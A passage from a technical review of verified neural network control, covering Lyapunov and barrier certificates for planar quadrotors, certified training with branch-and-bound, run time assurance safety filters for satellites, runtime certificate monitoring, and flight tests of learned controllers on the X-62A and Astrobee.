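The F-16 has too many state variables for current tools to check its barrier function at every state. A drone that moves only in a vertical plane has six state variables, and researchers have proved that neural network controllers bring it to a hover from every state in a specified region. A controller's region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which it is certain to bring the vehicle to its target. A proof usually covers only part of that region, so researchers compare methods by how large a part they can prove and how long the proof takes.

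### From a Lyapunov function to a safe region

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, set out the form of proof that later work on the quadrotor uses. They place a box around the hover state. The certified region consists of the states in that box where a Lyapunov function V is below a threshold ρ. V is zero at the hover state and positive everywhere else. For every state x in the region, the next state x′ must meet two conditions:

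- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1.
- x′ is still in the box.

Together these conditions keep x′ in the region, so they apply again at the next step, and V shrinks by at least a fraction κ at every step. If κ is 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps and keeps falling towards zero. V is zero only at the hover state, so the drone settles there.

The docking certificates required V to fall by a fixed amount at each step, which is possible only until the deputy arrives. The quadrotor proof requires V to fall by a fraction of its current value, which can continue forever, so it also covers the drone after it reaches its target.

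As with any Lyapunov function, the edge of the region is also a barrier if the region contains no unsafe states. Suppose the state consists only of the drone's height h in metres above the hover point and its vertical speed v in metres per second, and let V = 4h² + v². If the floor is 0.5 m below the hover point, every state at or below the floor has a V of at least 4 × 0.5² = 1, so the region with ρ = 1 excludes them all. A drone descending through the hover point at 0.9 m/s has V = 0.81, so it will not reach the floor. At 1.1 m/s, V is 1.21 and the proof does not apply.

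The proof covers the drone only at each time step. At 100 steps per second, a drone descending at less than 1 m/s moves less than 1 cm between steps, so a slightly lower ρ would allow for that movement. The quadrotor experiments required the drone to stay in the box but defined no other unsafe states. An engineer with a floor or wall to avoid would have to choose ρ so that the proved region excludes it.

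### The planar quadrotor and its lidar version

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, study a drone with a rotor on each side. Its six state variables are its horizontal and vertical position, its tilt θ, and the rates at which these three change. The rotors produce thrusts u₁ and u₂, which accelerate the drone as follows:

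horizontal acceleration = −(u₁ + u₂) sin θ / m

vertical acceleration = (u₁ + u₂) cos θ / m − g

angular acceleration = l(u₁ − u₂) / I

Here m is the drone's mass (0.486 kg), g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the distance from the centre to each rotor, and I is the drone's resistance to rotation. The drone must tilt to move sideways, and tilting reduces its lift. The verifier must bound the sine and cosine of the tilt angle as well as the controller's output.

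The box extends 0.75 m from the hover point along each axis. It includes every tilt, speeds of up to 4 m/s along each axis, and rotation of up to 3 radians per second.

This controller receives the drone's exact state. In a harder version, the controller receives only four distance readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. The model leaves out horizontal position and speed, so the true state has four variables: height, tilt and their rates of change. The drone hovers 1 m above the ground, and its four beams point downwards across an angle of about 54 degrees. When the drone is level, both outer beams read 1.12 m. If it tilts by 10 degrees, one reads 1.04 m and the other 1.25 m, so the difference reveals the tilt, but none of the beams measures speed.

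The controller therefore uses an estimate of the state. At each step, a program predicts the next state from the previous estimate and calculates the lidar readings expected in that state. A second neural network, the observer, corrects the prediction using the difference between the expected and actual readings.

A wrong estimate can lead to the wrong thrust, so the proof has to include the estimation errors. It covers eight variables, four for the true state and four for the errors. This makes the certificate harder to use in flight. The docking spacecraft can calculate V from its measured state, but the drone cannot, because its estimation errors are unknown during flight. The operator has to know in advance that the first estimate will be accurate enough. For example, the box allows a height error of at most 5 cm. The model also assumes noise-free lidar readings.

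### Bounding a network over a box of states

α,β-CROWN checks the quadrotor conditions by bounding a function over a box of states and cutting the box in two wherever the bound is too loose. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues call these two procedures bound propagation and branch-and-bound.

Suppose the verifier has to prove that this function is positive for every x between 0 and 4:

F(x) = 1.5 − x + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

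The true minimum of F(x) is 0.5, at x = 1, but the verifier does not have this value. The input to the ReLU neuron ranges from −1 to 3, so the neuron may be on or off. Its output is never negative, so F(x) ≥ 1.5 − x. At x = 4 this lower bound is −2.5, so the result is inconclusive.

The verifier cuts the box at 2 and continues:

- From 2 to 4, the neuron is always on and F(x) = x − 0.5, which is at least 1.5. This half needs no more work.
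- From 0 to 2, the neuron may still be on or off. The lower limit is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the verifier cuts this half at 1.
- From 0 to 1, the neuron is always off and F(x) = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5.
- From 1 to 2, the neuron is always on and F(x) = x − 0.5, which is also at least 0.5.

These results prove that F is positive for every x between 0 and 4.

A cruder method would track only the range of each term. For x between 2 and 4, −x can be as low as −4 and the ReLU term as low as 2, which gives a lower limit of 1.5 − 4 + 2 = −0.5, even though no single x produces both values. Bound propagation avoids this by keeping each limit as a formula in x until the last step.

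The verifier can also use a better line. A ReLU neuron's output is always at least half its input, so F(x) ≥ 1.5 − x + (x − 1) = 0.5, which proves the property for the original box without any cuts. α,β-CROWN can adjust the slopes of its lines automatically to find such bounds.

When there are several state variables, α,β-CROWN usually multiplies the width of the box in each variable by the steepness of the bound in that direction. It then cuts the variable with the largest product, since that cut is likely to improve the limit most.

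### Training on boxes instead of points

The counterexample loop in the docking work trains the networks at individual states, but a network can satisfy a condition at every state and still take a long time to verify. The function F has no counterexamples, so the loop would not change it, even though the first limit was −2.5.

Shi and colleagues use certified training, which works on the limits instead. Their training data are boxes that together fill the larger box around the hover state. For each one, the program calculates the largest violation that it cannot rule out, then adjusts the controller and V to reduce it. In the example, training might halve the weights on x and the ReLU neuron:

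F(x) = 1.5 − 0.5x + ReLU(x − 1)

The lower bound over the whole box rises from −2.5 to −0.5, and splitting the box once, at 2, is now enough to finish the proof. Certified training tends to produce networks like this one because its penalty comes from the same kind of calculation the verifier uses later.

The full box around the hover state is much too large to give a useful limit, so the program splits it into smaller boxes during training. After each pass through the data, it splits every box it could not verify. It tries a cut along each variable and keeps the one that gives the lowest penalty. Difficult parts of the state space therefore end up with many small boxes, while easy parts keep a few large ones.

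For the lidar quadrotor, the data grew from about 44,000 boxes to 20 million. By the end of training, the program could verify 94% of them without splitting them further. α,β-CROWN then split the rest until it had proved the conditions everywhere. It examined 2.7 billion boxes, at nearly a million per second.

The training penalty has two other parts. One uses a gradient search to find the worst state in each box, which removes most counterexamples early. The other, like the start loss for the docking certificates, keeps the region from shrinking to almost nothing.

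This method trains the controller using only the certificate losses, without reinforcement learning. The controller is a two-layer network with only eight neurons in each hidden layer. For the quadrotor, V is a quadratic function with trained coefficients instead of a neural network. Its form guarantees that it is zero at the hover state and positive elsewhere, so the verifier does not have to check this.

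This method produces a new controller rather than a proof about one an engineer already has, such as a policy from reinforcement learning. The experiments measure the size of the region and the time needed to prove it, but do not compare how quickly or efficiently the drones fly.

### What certified training gained

Shi and colleagues compared their results with those of Yang and colleagues, who trained on counterexamples and used a classical linear controller to help choose which states the region should include:

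| Quadrotor | Training method | Training time | Verification time | Volume of proved region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | Counterexamples | 8 minutes | 1.1 hours | 3.29 |
| Exact state | Certified training | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds | 54.39 |
| Lidar | Counterexamples | 8 minutes | 8.9 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Lidar | Certified training | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

On the lidar quadrotor, the largest system tested, verification was more than 11 times faster and the region was 164 times larger. The whole process, including training, took 2.8 hours instead of 9. With exact state information, verification was 80 times faster, but training took longer, so the whole process took 1.5 hours instead of 1.2.

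The lidar result depended on reusing the training boxes. When α,β-CROWN started from the full box instead, it had not finished after 12 hours. For the drone with exact state information, it finished in 144 seconds even without the training boxes, so certified training alone made that controller much easier to verify.

The volumes are hard to picture because they multiply distances, angles and speeds. They also make the difference between the methods look larger than it is, because widening a region slightly in every variable greatly increases its volume. In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each variable.

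If the lidar region had the same proportions as the box, it would extend about 7 cm above and below the hover point and to a tilt of about 26 degrees, with all other variables at zero. The counterexample method's region would extend about 4 cm and 14 degrees. Even the larger region is small for outdoor flight, where a gust could easily push the drone more than 7 cm.

Shi and colleagues also proved a region of attraction for a second planar aircraft with six state variables, which takes off and lands vertically. Verification took 16 seconds. An earlier team had reported a controller for this aircraft, but Yang and colleagues found an error in that team's code, and training failed after they fixed it.

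### Larger regions with weaker evidence

A fixed box limits the size of the region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, let the box grow during training. They use a theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov about functions that rise to 1 exactly at the edge of the full region of attraction. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(a·D(x))

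where a is a positive constant and D(x) adds up the drone's distance from the target state, raised to a chosen power, over the whole flight from x. The function tanh turns any finite total into a number below 1. With a = 1, a total of 0.5 gives W = 0.46 and a total of 3 gives W = 0.995. If the drone never settles, the total is infinite and W is 1.

Among the quadrotor methods, this one comes closest to reinforcement learning. The training program simulates only a short piece of the flight, sometimes just 0.01 seconds, and uses the network's current estimate of W for the rest. Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate future rewards similarly. The method also uses their actor–critic design, which trains one network to evaluate states and another to choose actions. It has no separate task reward, because the accumulated distance used to train the controller also defines the Lyapunov function.

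In the first stage, the program samples states on both sides of the region's current edge and expands the box to contain the flights that settle. In the second stage, it trains on counterexamples to remove them. Both stages were necessary in tests on the planar quadrotor. After the first stage alone, all the sampled flights settled, but a gradient search still found violations. With training on counterexamples alone, not all the sampled flights settled.

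With exact state information, the full method produced regions with an average volume of 6.6 million, about 150,000 times the average for Shi and colleagues' method in the same comparison. That ratio is equivalent to a region about seven times as wide in each variable. The average volume is also more than 1,000 times that of the entire box Shi and colleagues used, so no method confined to that box could have matched it.

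However, this larger region has no full proof, only a gradient search that found no counterexamples for any of the five trained controllers. The verifier proved only that the drone cannot leave the set where V is at most 0.2, which took 58 hours. It checked a thin band where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001, which a drone would have to cross to escape because the model uses continuous time. The result works as a barrier, but it does not show that the drone reaches a hover.

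Continuous time also makes the full proof harder. V's rate of change is a sum of products, each a partial derivative of V times the rate of change of one state variable, and linear bounds on products tend to be loose. The largest system for which Li and colleagues proved the full decrease condition was a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, and the proof took 21 hours.

They also trained a controller for a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions and has 12 state variables. Long gradient searches often still found counterexamples. More than a million simulated flights starting in the region all reached the target, which puts the failure rate below about 3 in a million at 95% confidence. The counterexamples don't contradict the simulations, because V can rise briefly during a flight that still ends at the target.

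### What current verification tools can check

Current verifiers can handle networks with millions of weights when the property concerns small changes to one image. The networks in the quadrotor proofs are tiny by comparison. A region of attraction is harder to verify because the verifier has to cover a large range of every state variable at once. Shi and colleagues say the main limit of their method is that it applies to low-dimensional systems. To reach larger ones, they suggest splitting the ranges of neurons inside the network as well as the ranges of the state variables.

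The 2026 competition for neural network verifiers included a problem set based on the quadrotor work. According to Ladner and colleagues, it has 80 problems, with an average time limit of 27 seconds. For each problem, the verifier must determine whether the Lyapunov conditions hold in a randomly chosen band of values of V. The problems replace the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, which avoids sines and cosines. A proof therefore applies to this small network, and an engineer would have to bound the network's error before relying on the result for a drone. Another set covers safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables.

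α,β-CROWN won the competition, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, none from Vibecheck and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They treat a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so some wrong proofs may have gone unnoticed. Checking an important certificate with both of the leading tools would be a sensible precaution.

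### Certificates written by language models

In *LLM2Cert* (October 2026), a language model writes each certificate as a formula, along with a controller if the system needs one. Solvers try to prove most of the required conditions, with a 30-second limit for each. An AI agent tries to prove the rest in Lean, using the error messages to repair failed proofs. The system proved certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark problems, compared with 63 when the model had one attempt without feedback. It proved 57 with solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. Of the 51 problems that at least one of five earlier tools could attempt, it proved 40, while the earlier tools together proved 11 under the same exact conditions. Lean is especially useful for conditions with functions such as cosines, which many solvers cannot handle exactly. The language model writes the controllers without reinforcement learning or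 certificate losses, and its instructions favour simple formulas. The method therefore does not yet verify an existing neural network flight controller, and it does not try to maximise the proved region.

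## Barrier functions that correct a satellite policy in training and in operation

Each proof described so far applies to one policy, so an engineer who retrains that policy has to verify it again. Run time assurance checks individual actions instead. A safety filter between the policy and the thrusters replaces any action that would break a safety rule. The actions can come from any policy, or from a person using a joystick. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has developed such filters for satellites with learned policies, and its researchers have measured how a filter affects training.

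### The nearest safe action

The filter relies on a barrier function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, the opposite of the sign used in earlier sections. For the docking speed limit, h is the limit minus the deputy's speed. If the policy proposes the action u_des in state x, the filter returns the action u that solves this problem:

minimize ‖u − u_des‖² over all actions u that the vehicle can perform

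subject to ḣ(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ 0

The first line makes the returned action as close as possible to the proposed one. In the second, ḣ is the rate at which h would change under action u, and the positive constant γ sets how quickly the vehicle may approach the limit. h can fall quickly when the vehicle is far from the limit, where h is large, but cannot fall at all at the limit, where h is zero. It can therefore shrink towards zero but never pass it. For a spacecraft, ḣ depends linearly on the thrust, so a computer can solve the problem quickly.

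Suppose the deputy is 10 m from the chief and closing at 0.21 m/s along a straight line, and ignore the orbital forces. The speed limit there is 0.2205 m/s, so h is 0.0105. A closing thrust of F newtons raises the 12 kg deputy's speed by F/12 m/s every second. The limit itself falls by about 0.0004 m/s every second as the deputy gets closer. With γ = 1, the rule becomes

−0.0004 − F/12 + 0.0105 ≥ 0

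which allows a closing thrust of up to about 0.12 N. If the policy requests 1 N, the filter cuts it to 0.12 N. It leaves any smaller request unchanged, including a request to brake. Without the filter, a thrust of 1 N would take the deputy over the limit in about an eighth of a second.

With γ = 0.1, the filter would allow less than 0.01 N in the same state, which is very cautious. With γ = 10, it would allow the full 1 N for a moment and then cut it sharply. The rule also assumes that the filter recalculates continuously. If the deputy held its thrust for one second, it would end almost exactly at the limit with γ = 1, but about 0.01 m/s over it with γ = 2. A filter therefore has to run often or use a version of the rule designed for discrete steps.

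Rules about position need a different barrier. If h is the distance to the chief minus a safe distance, ḣ depends only on the current velocity, so no choice of thrust affects the rule until it is too late. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, solve this by accounting for the distance the deputy needs to stop:

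h = √(2a(d − 15)) − s

Here d is the distance to the chief in metres, s is the closing speed, a is the maximum braking deceleration, and 15 m is the combined radius of the two spacecraft. If a is 0.083 m/s², a deputy 65 m away may close at up to 2.9 m/s, because it can stop from that speed in the remaining 50 m.

### When no permitted action satisfies the rule

A deputy within the speed limit can always satisfy the rule by braking, but one far above the limit may not be able to. For example, at 10 m and 0.35 m/s, h is −0.13. With γ = 1, the rule requires h to rise by 0.13 per second, but full braking raises it by only 0.083 per second. The optimization problem then has no solution, even though the deputy should still brake.

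A filter that enforces several rules may find no action that satisfies them all, even when the spacecraft has not broken any of them. For example, a satellite may have to turn a sensor away from the Sun and keep its antenna towards the Earth while its reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that rotate it, are near their top speed. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) studied a filter with rules of this kind in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*. In their simulations, if the filter found no solution, the spacecraft carried out the unfiltered action, so it had no protection when the rules were hardest to satisfy.

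To make this rarer, they allowed the filter to break the antenna rule when necessary. They chose that rule because a satellite only needs to contact its ground station at certain times. The filter may fall short of the rule by an amount δ, but doing so adds pδ² to the quantity it minimizes, with p around 10¹². A shortfall of 0.001 adds a million, far more than any change to the action would add, so the filter falls short only when it has no alternative. Engineers can relax several rules this way, but at least one must stay strict.

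McQuinn and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs of 2,000 seconds each. Every run started from a random state that satisfied all the rules, and the controller requested no rotation. In 84 runs, or 1.7%, the satellite still broke at least one rule other than the antenna rule. In about half of those, the sensor pointed too close to the Sun. Failures were more common when two of the wheels started near their top speed. The simulations included no disturbances or sensor errors, so neither caused the failures.

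A satellite that satisfies every rule now may later reach a state where no suitable action exists. To rule this out, engineers would have to find a smaller set of states and prove that the filter can always find a suitable action from them. This is much like proving a certificate, except that the proof depends on what the vehicle can do rather than what one policy chooses.

### Training with and without a filter

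An engineer can add the filter after training or use it during training as well. Using it during training prevents crashes, but the policy may never learn to fly safely without it. To investigate this, Hamilton and colleagues, whose results for the speed penalty appeared earlier, trained 880 policies, ten for each combination of task, algorithm, filter and training arrangement. They then tested every policy with the filter on and off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking in two and three dimensions.

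They compared five training arrangements:

- no filter and no penalty
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking a safety rule
- a filter with no penalty
- a filter, with a penalty each time it intervenes
- a filter, with its corrected action recorded in the training data as if the policy had chosen it

They also compared four filters for docking. Two returned the safe action nearest to the proposed one, and two switched to a backup controller when the proposed action was unsafe. Within each pair, one filter identified safe states with a formula and the other by simulating the spacecraft's future path under the backup controller.

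These are the results for two-dimensional docking with proximal policy optimization (PPO), for policies that trained with a filter:

| Filter | Penalty for interventions | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Unsafe steps per flight, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, formula | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Switching, formula | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Switching, simulation | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
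| Switching, simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Nearest action, formula | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Nearest action, formula | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Nearest action, simulation | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Nearest action, simulation | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

Most of these policies came to depend on the filter. Without it, all but one group broke a safety rule on more than 100 steps per flight. Policies trained with a penalty and no filter averaged about one unsafe step per flight, in both two and three dimensions.

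The size of the penalties may explain why penalizing interventions usually failed here. Each intervention subtracted 0.001 points from the score, while each step above the speed limit subtracted at least 0.1. With the nearest-action filters, the penalized policies relied on about 200 corrections per flight, which subtracted only 0.2 points from a score of roughly 2. The switching filter with a formula seems to have intervened only after the deputy had slightly exceeded the limit, because policies trained with it and no intervention penalty scored about −22 per flight even with the filter on, and only the speed penalty could produce such a low score. Relying on that filter therefore lowered the score about 100 times as much, and the penalized policies learned not to rely on it. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the intervention penalty's size to future work.

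Recording the filter's corrected action during training, instead of the policy's own, worked worst. With PPO, almost none of the policies trained this way docked, with or without the filter. On the pendulum task, the filter kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps, but without it the pendulum fell after an average of 65. PPO improves a policy by comparing actions that the policy itself chose, so recording the filter's actions probably distorted its updates.

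A filter can also make a good policy worse. In three-dimensional docking, policies trained with only the penalty completed the maneuver in 80% of flights without a filter. With the simulation-based nearest-action filter, they completed it in 3%, because the filter changed the action on every step.

Hamilton and colleagues preferred the penalty alone but recommended a penalized filter when training itself had to be safe. The evidence for the penalty is strong, but the evidence that a filter improves docking is weak. The best filtered group docked in 89% of flights with the filter off, but the four groups that trained with only the penalty, apparently under identical conditions, ranged from 68% to 93%, so the 89% could easily be luck. For a policy trained in simulation, I think this favors penalizing violations, testing the result without a filter, and adding the filter for operation.

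*Learning When to Act* (2026) found more benefit from a filter on pendulum, cart-pole and quadrotor tasks. With the filter and its penalty both removed, the policies needed more frequent control updates, and a measure of the quadrotor's state error tripled. The experiment does not show which of the two helped.

### Inspecting another satellite

Dunlap and colleagues trained policies for the inspection task that the laboratory took up after its work on docking. Each policy controls movement and rotation, and the filter enforces rules about speed, distance, pointing, temperature and battery charge. One rule requires the deputy to miss the chief even if the deputy's thrusters fail. The barrier for that rule is the smallest distance between the two spacecraft during the next 500 seconds of unpowered drift, minus the 15 m collision distance.

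The policy chose an action every 10 seconds, and the filter corrected it every second. Dunlap and colleagues trained ten policies with the filter and ten without, then tested each on the same 100 starting conditions:

| Measure | Trained and tested without the filter | Trained and tested with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent breaking any rule | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Time to finish the inspection | 3,031 seconds | 3,264 seconds |
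| Fuel use, as total change in velocity | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Reward | 2.15 | 2.02 |

Filtered and unfiltered policies both completed the inspection, but the filtered ones used 46% more fuel. The filter helped most at the start of training, when unfiltered policies soon crashed, flew away or ran out of power. Even then, filtered policies lasted long enough to inspect nearly everything. The remaining violations with the filter occurred when rules conflicted and the filter slightly broke the less important ones.

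The comparison probably overstates the filter's advantage. Most of the unfiltered policies' violations were of the speed limit, and the reward did not penalize speeding. Hamilton and colleagues had found such a penalty very effective. Dunlap and colleagues also tested each policy only under the conditions in which it had trained, so the results do not show whether the filtered policies depended on the filter, or how much fuel the unfiltered policies would use with a filter added after training.

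### Tests on drones and spacecraft processors

The laboratory combined this work in a three-year program called Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS). Hobbs and colleagues report that the program's filters handled 14 safety constraints at once. They used the nearest-action method where possible and a switching filter for rules that do not fit that method, such as a limit on total fuel use. They concluded that policies trained with a filter come to depend on it in risky states unless the reward discourages this.

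The program also designed an interface through which a human operator can change a limit, reprioritize the rules or switch one off during a mission. This is useful when the mission changes, but each adjustment also alters what the filter guarantees. Hobbs and colleagues left operator testing for future work.

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, tested learned inspection policies and their filter on drones that imitate the motion of satellites. They first gave the controller simulated data, then the drones' measured positions and velocities. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the controller stayed on task and obeyed the safety rules despite the disturbances of real flight. In a separate test at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person steered a rotating platform with a joystick, and a filter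 kept the platform's sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone.

Spacecraft computers are often much slower than those on the ground, so the team also measured computing time. On commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, the policies and most versions of the filter took well under 2 milliseconds per decision. The filter ran faster when the policy proposed safe actions, which is another reason to train a policy that rarely needs correction.

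The spacecraft keeps moving while the filter computes, so even a short computing time matters. In *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) tighten the rule so that the margin covers both the delay before a new action takes effect and the delay before a later action can replace it. In the straight-line example, full closing thrust reduces the left side of the rule by about 0.084 per second. A delay of 2 milliseconds therefore lowers the permitted thrust only from 0.121 to 0.117 N, but with a delay of 0.1 seconds the filter would have to order about 0.08 N of braking. Ogri and colleagues also run the optimization only when the remaining margin is small or the current action has drifted too far from the desired one. In a simulated spacecraft approach, this kept the spacecraft safe with fewer calculations than a filter on a fixed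 schedule.

### Checking a certificate during flight

A computer on the spacecraft can also check a neural certificate that was too difficult to verify before launch. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the certificate only near the states that the spacecraft is about to visit. This takes much less computation, since a flight path might need 100 grid points, while a full grid over six state variables needs 10¹².

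The monitor does not need access to the policy. At each step, it uses the vehicle's equations of motion and thrust limits to calculate a region containing every state the spacecraft could reach within a set time. If that region contains no unsafe states, the flight continues. Otherwise, the monitor finds the certificate's boundary between the current state and an unsafe state and checks whether the certificate's conditions hold there.

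Because the certificate is a ReLU network, the monitor can check it one linear region at a time. It starts with the region where it found the boundary, then checks the neighbouring regions that the spacecraft could reach. If a condition fails in any of them, the monitor triggers a backup controller or another emergency response.

The warning has to come early enough for that response to work. If the response needs 2 seconds and the monitor observes the spacecraft every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must look 2.2 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.1 seconds. The extra 0.2 seconds covers the current check and the wait for the next one. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, whenever the monitor gives no warning, the certificate is valid along the coming stretch of flight.

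The monitor's test case was a simulated satellite rendezvous with six state variables. The exact verifier, SEEV, proved the two smallest certificates valid in 50 and 253 seconds. It did not finish checking a certificate network with eight layers of 16 neurons within two hours, and it proved that one with 16 such layers was invalid. The monitor found violations in both larger networks and took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. The guarantee, however, requires every check to finish on time, and checks take longer near the certificate's boundary.

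For the invalid network, the monitor gave a warning in 5 of 323 simulated flights when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Many of the flights with warnings might have stayed safe, because the calculated region includes states the policy would never reach. A longer lookahead gives the backup controller more time but interrupts more flights.

### Comparing the guarantees

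A filter keeps the spacecraft safe under any policy, including a newly retrained one, as long as the filter's model, barrier and thrust limits are correct and it can always find a permitted action. An error in any of these can be dangerous. For example, the stopping-distance rule above allows a speed of 2.9 m/s at 65 m, but if the thrusters produce only half the expected force, the deputy needs 100 m to stop and hits the chief.

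A Lyapunov barrier certificate covers only one policy and also depends on an accurate model, but it proves that the policy is safe without corrections and will reach its goal. A safety filter does not prove that a policy will reach its goal, as shown by the policies that docked in only 3% of flights.

Adding a filter to a verified policy can invalidate its safety proof. The filter limits how quickly the spacecraft can approach a boundary, so it may change an action that the certificate has shown to be safe. The spacecraft then follows a path that the proof does not cover, and it may never dock.

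A switching filter could avoid this by using the verified docking policy as its backup. An unverified policy, perhaps one that uses less fuel, would control the satellite as long as its next action kept the certificate's value at or below β. Otherwise, the verified policy would take over and finish the docking. The unverified policy could still circle forever inside the certified region, so the filter would also need a time limit after which the verified policy takes over permanently.

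## Learned controllers that have flown and the evidence behind them

Learned policies have flown a fighter aircraft, a robot inside the International Space Station and a small satellite. The teams tested these policies extensively and included a simpler system that could take over, but they reported no formal certificate for any of the policies.

### Dogfights with the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School tests experimental flight controls on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. In December 2022 the school and DARPA, the US military's research agency, began flying it with learned policies, which they call AI agents. In September 2023 the agents fought simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams began with defensive manoeuvres and built up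 to nose-to-nose attacks. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them little more than a second apart if that was their closing speed.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents learned to dogfight through "billions" of simulations rather than from pilots' reports. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, also describes extensive reinforcement learning in *Autonomy for the World*.

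Real flight did not match the simulation exactly. Shield AI (2025) gives the example of an agent that closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. The pilots recommended a rule of thumb that controls closing speed based on distance from the target, much like the speed limit in the docking task. Engineers added the rule to training, and the agent flew more precisely and safely in later tests.

Two pilots sat in the cockpit and could switch the agent off. A separate system of "safety trips", which dates from the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot, according to The Air Current. This protection doesn't depend on which agent is flying. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the team could therefore update an agent and fly it again within hours without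 airworthiness problems.

Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, in which the pilots never had to take over. Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 came before the dogfights. With no takeovers in 21 flights, the true rate could still be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence. That figure assumes 21 repetitions of the same flight, but the pilots switched between agents, and the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing.

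Kohler does not report how often the safety trips disengaged an agent. Breaking Defense reported in *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) that officials also withheld the results of the dogfights. The flights are good evidence that the Air Force can test learned agents safely, which was their stated purpose, but much weaker evidence about the reliability of any one agent.

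The X-62A has also flown a safety filter built from barrier functions. In September 2024 Singletary and colleagues completed all 14 of their planned tests of the filter, which corrected a human pilot's commands. In some tests the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter that corrects a neural network's commands instead, tested only in simulation. The network, trained with reinforcement learning, set the X-62A's throttle, roll rate and load factor, and the filter kept the aircraft from colliding.

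### New flights in 2026

The early agents worked under narrow conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the teams used a fixed task, fixed inputs and outputs, and a fixed training method, and that the X-62A's agents received no data from real-world sensors.

That last limitation no longer applies. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents using infrared sensor data carried out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the aircraft followed AI commands within limits set by the user in two test programmes, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS.

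In another project, students at the school defined a missile-evasion task and helped to train an agent for it in hours. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) adds that the students gave feedback on software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. A team relying on a certificate would need a similar comparison to check its model.

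In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that a learned agent under human supervision was also controlling an F-16 converted from the standard fleet.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a learned controller that steers a small fixed-wing interceptor towards a target. The first flight tests went badly, and the cause could have been either the controller or the system that located the target. The team switched to a virtual target, which let them test the controller separately, and it then behaved much as it had in simulation. It flew six engagements with a stationary virtual target and eight with a moving one.

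In training, each engagement ended when the aircraft reached the target. In flight, the aircraft continued past the target, and in three of the six stationary tests it then turned aggressively to bring the target back into view. Anyone certifying this interceptor would have to specify what it should do after reaching the target. The proof behind the docking certificates also covers the vehicle only until it first reaches its goal.

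### A robot inside the space station

On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory used a learned policy to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot about 30 cm across that moves inside the space station using electric fans. In their paper on the experiment, called APIARY, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) say they believe this was the first time reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying robot in space.

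The policy received the robot's position error, orientation error, velocity and rotation rate, and returned a force and a torque. It replaced only the part of Astrobee's software that normally calculates these commands. The existing software still estimated the robot's position and divided the force among the fans.

Chapin and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimization in a simulator without gravity. The reward favoured smaller errors and penalised fast motion. During training they varied the goal and, in some experiments, the robot's mass. They tested the policy in simulations of the station and of a ground laboratory, and on a real Astrobee gliding on air over a granite table. The robot completed the movements, but it drifted sideways and rotated more than it did under NASA's standard controller.

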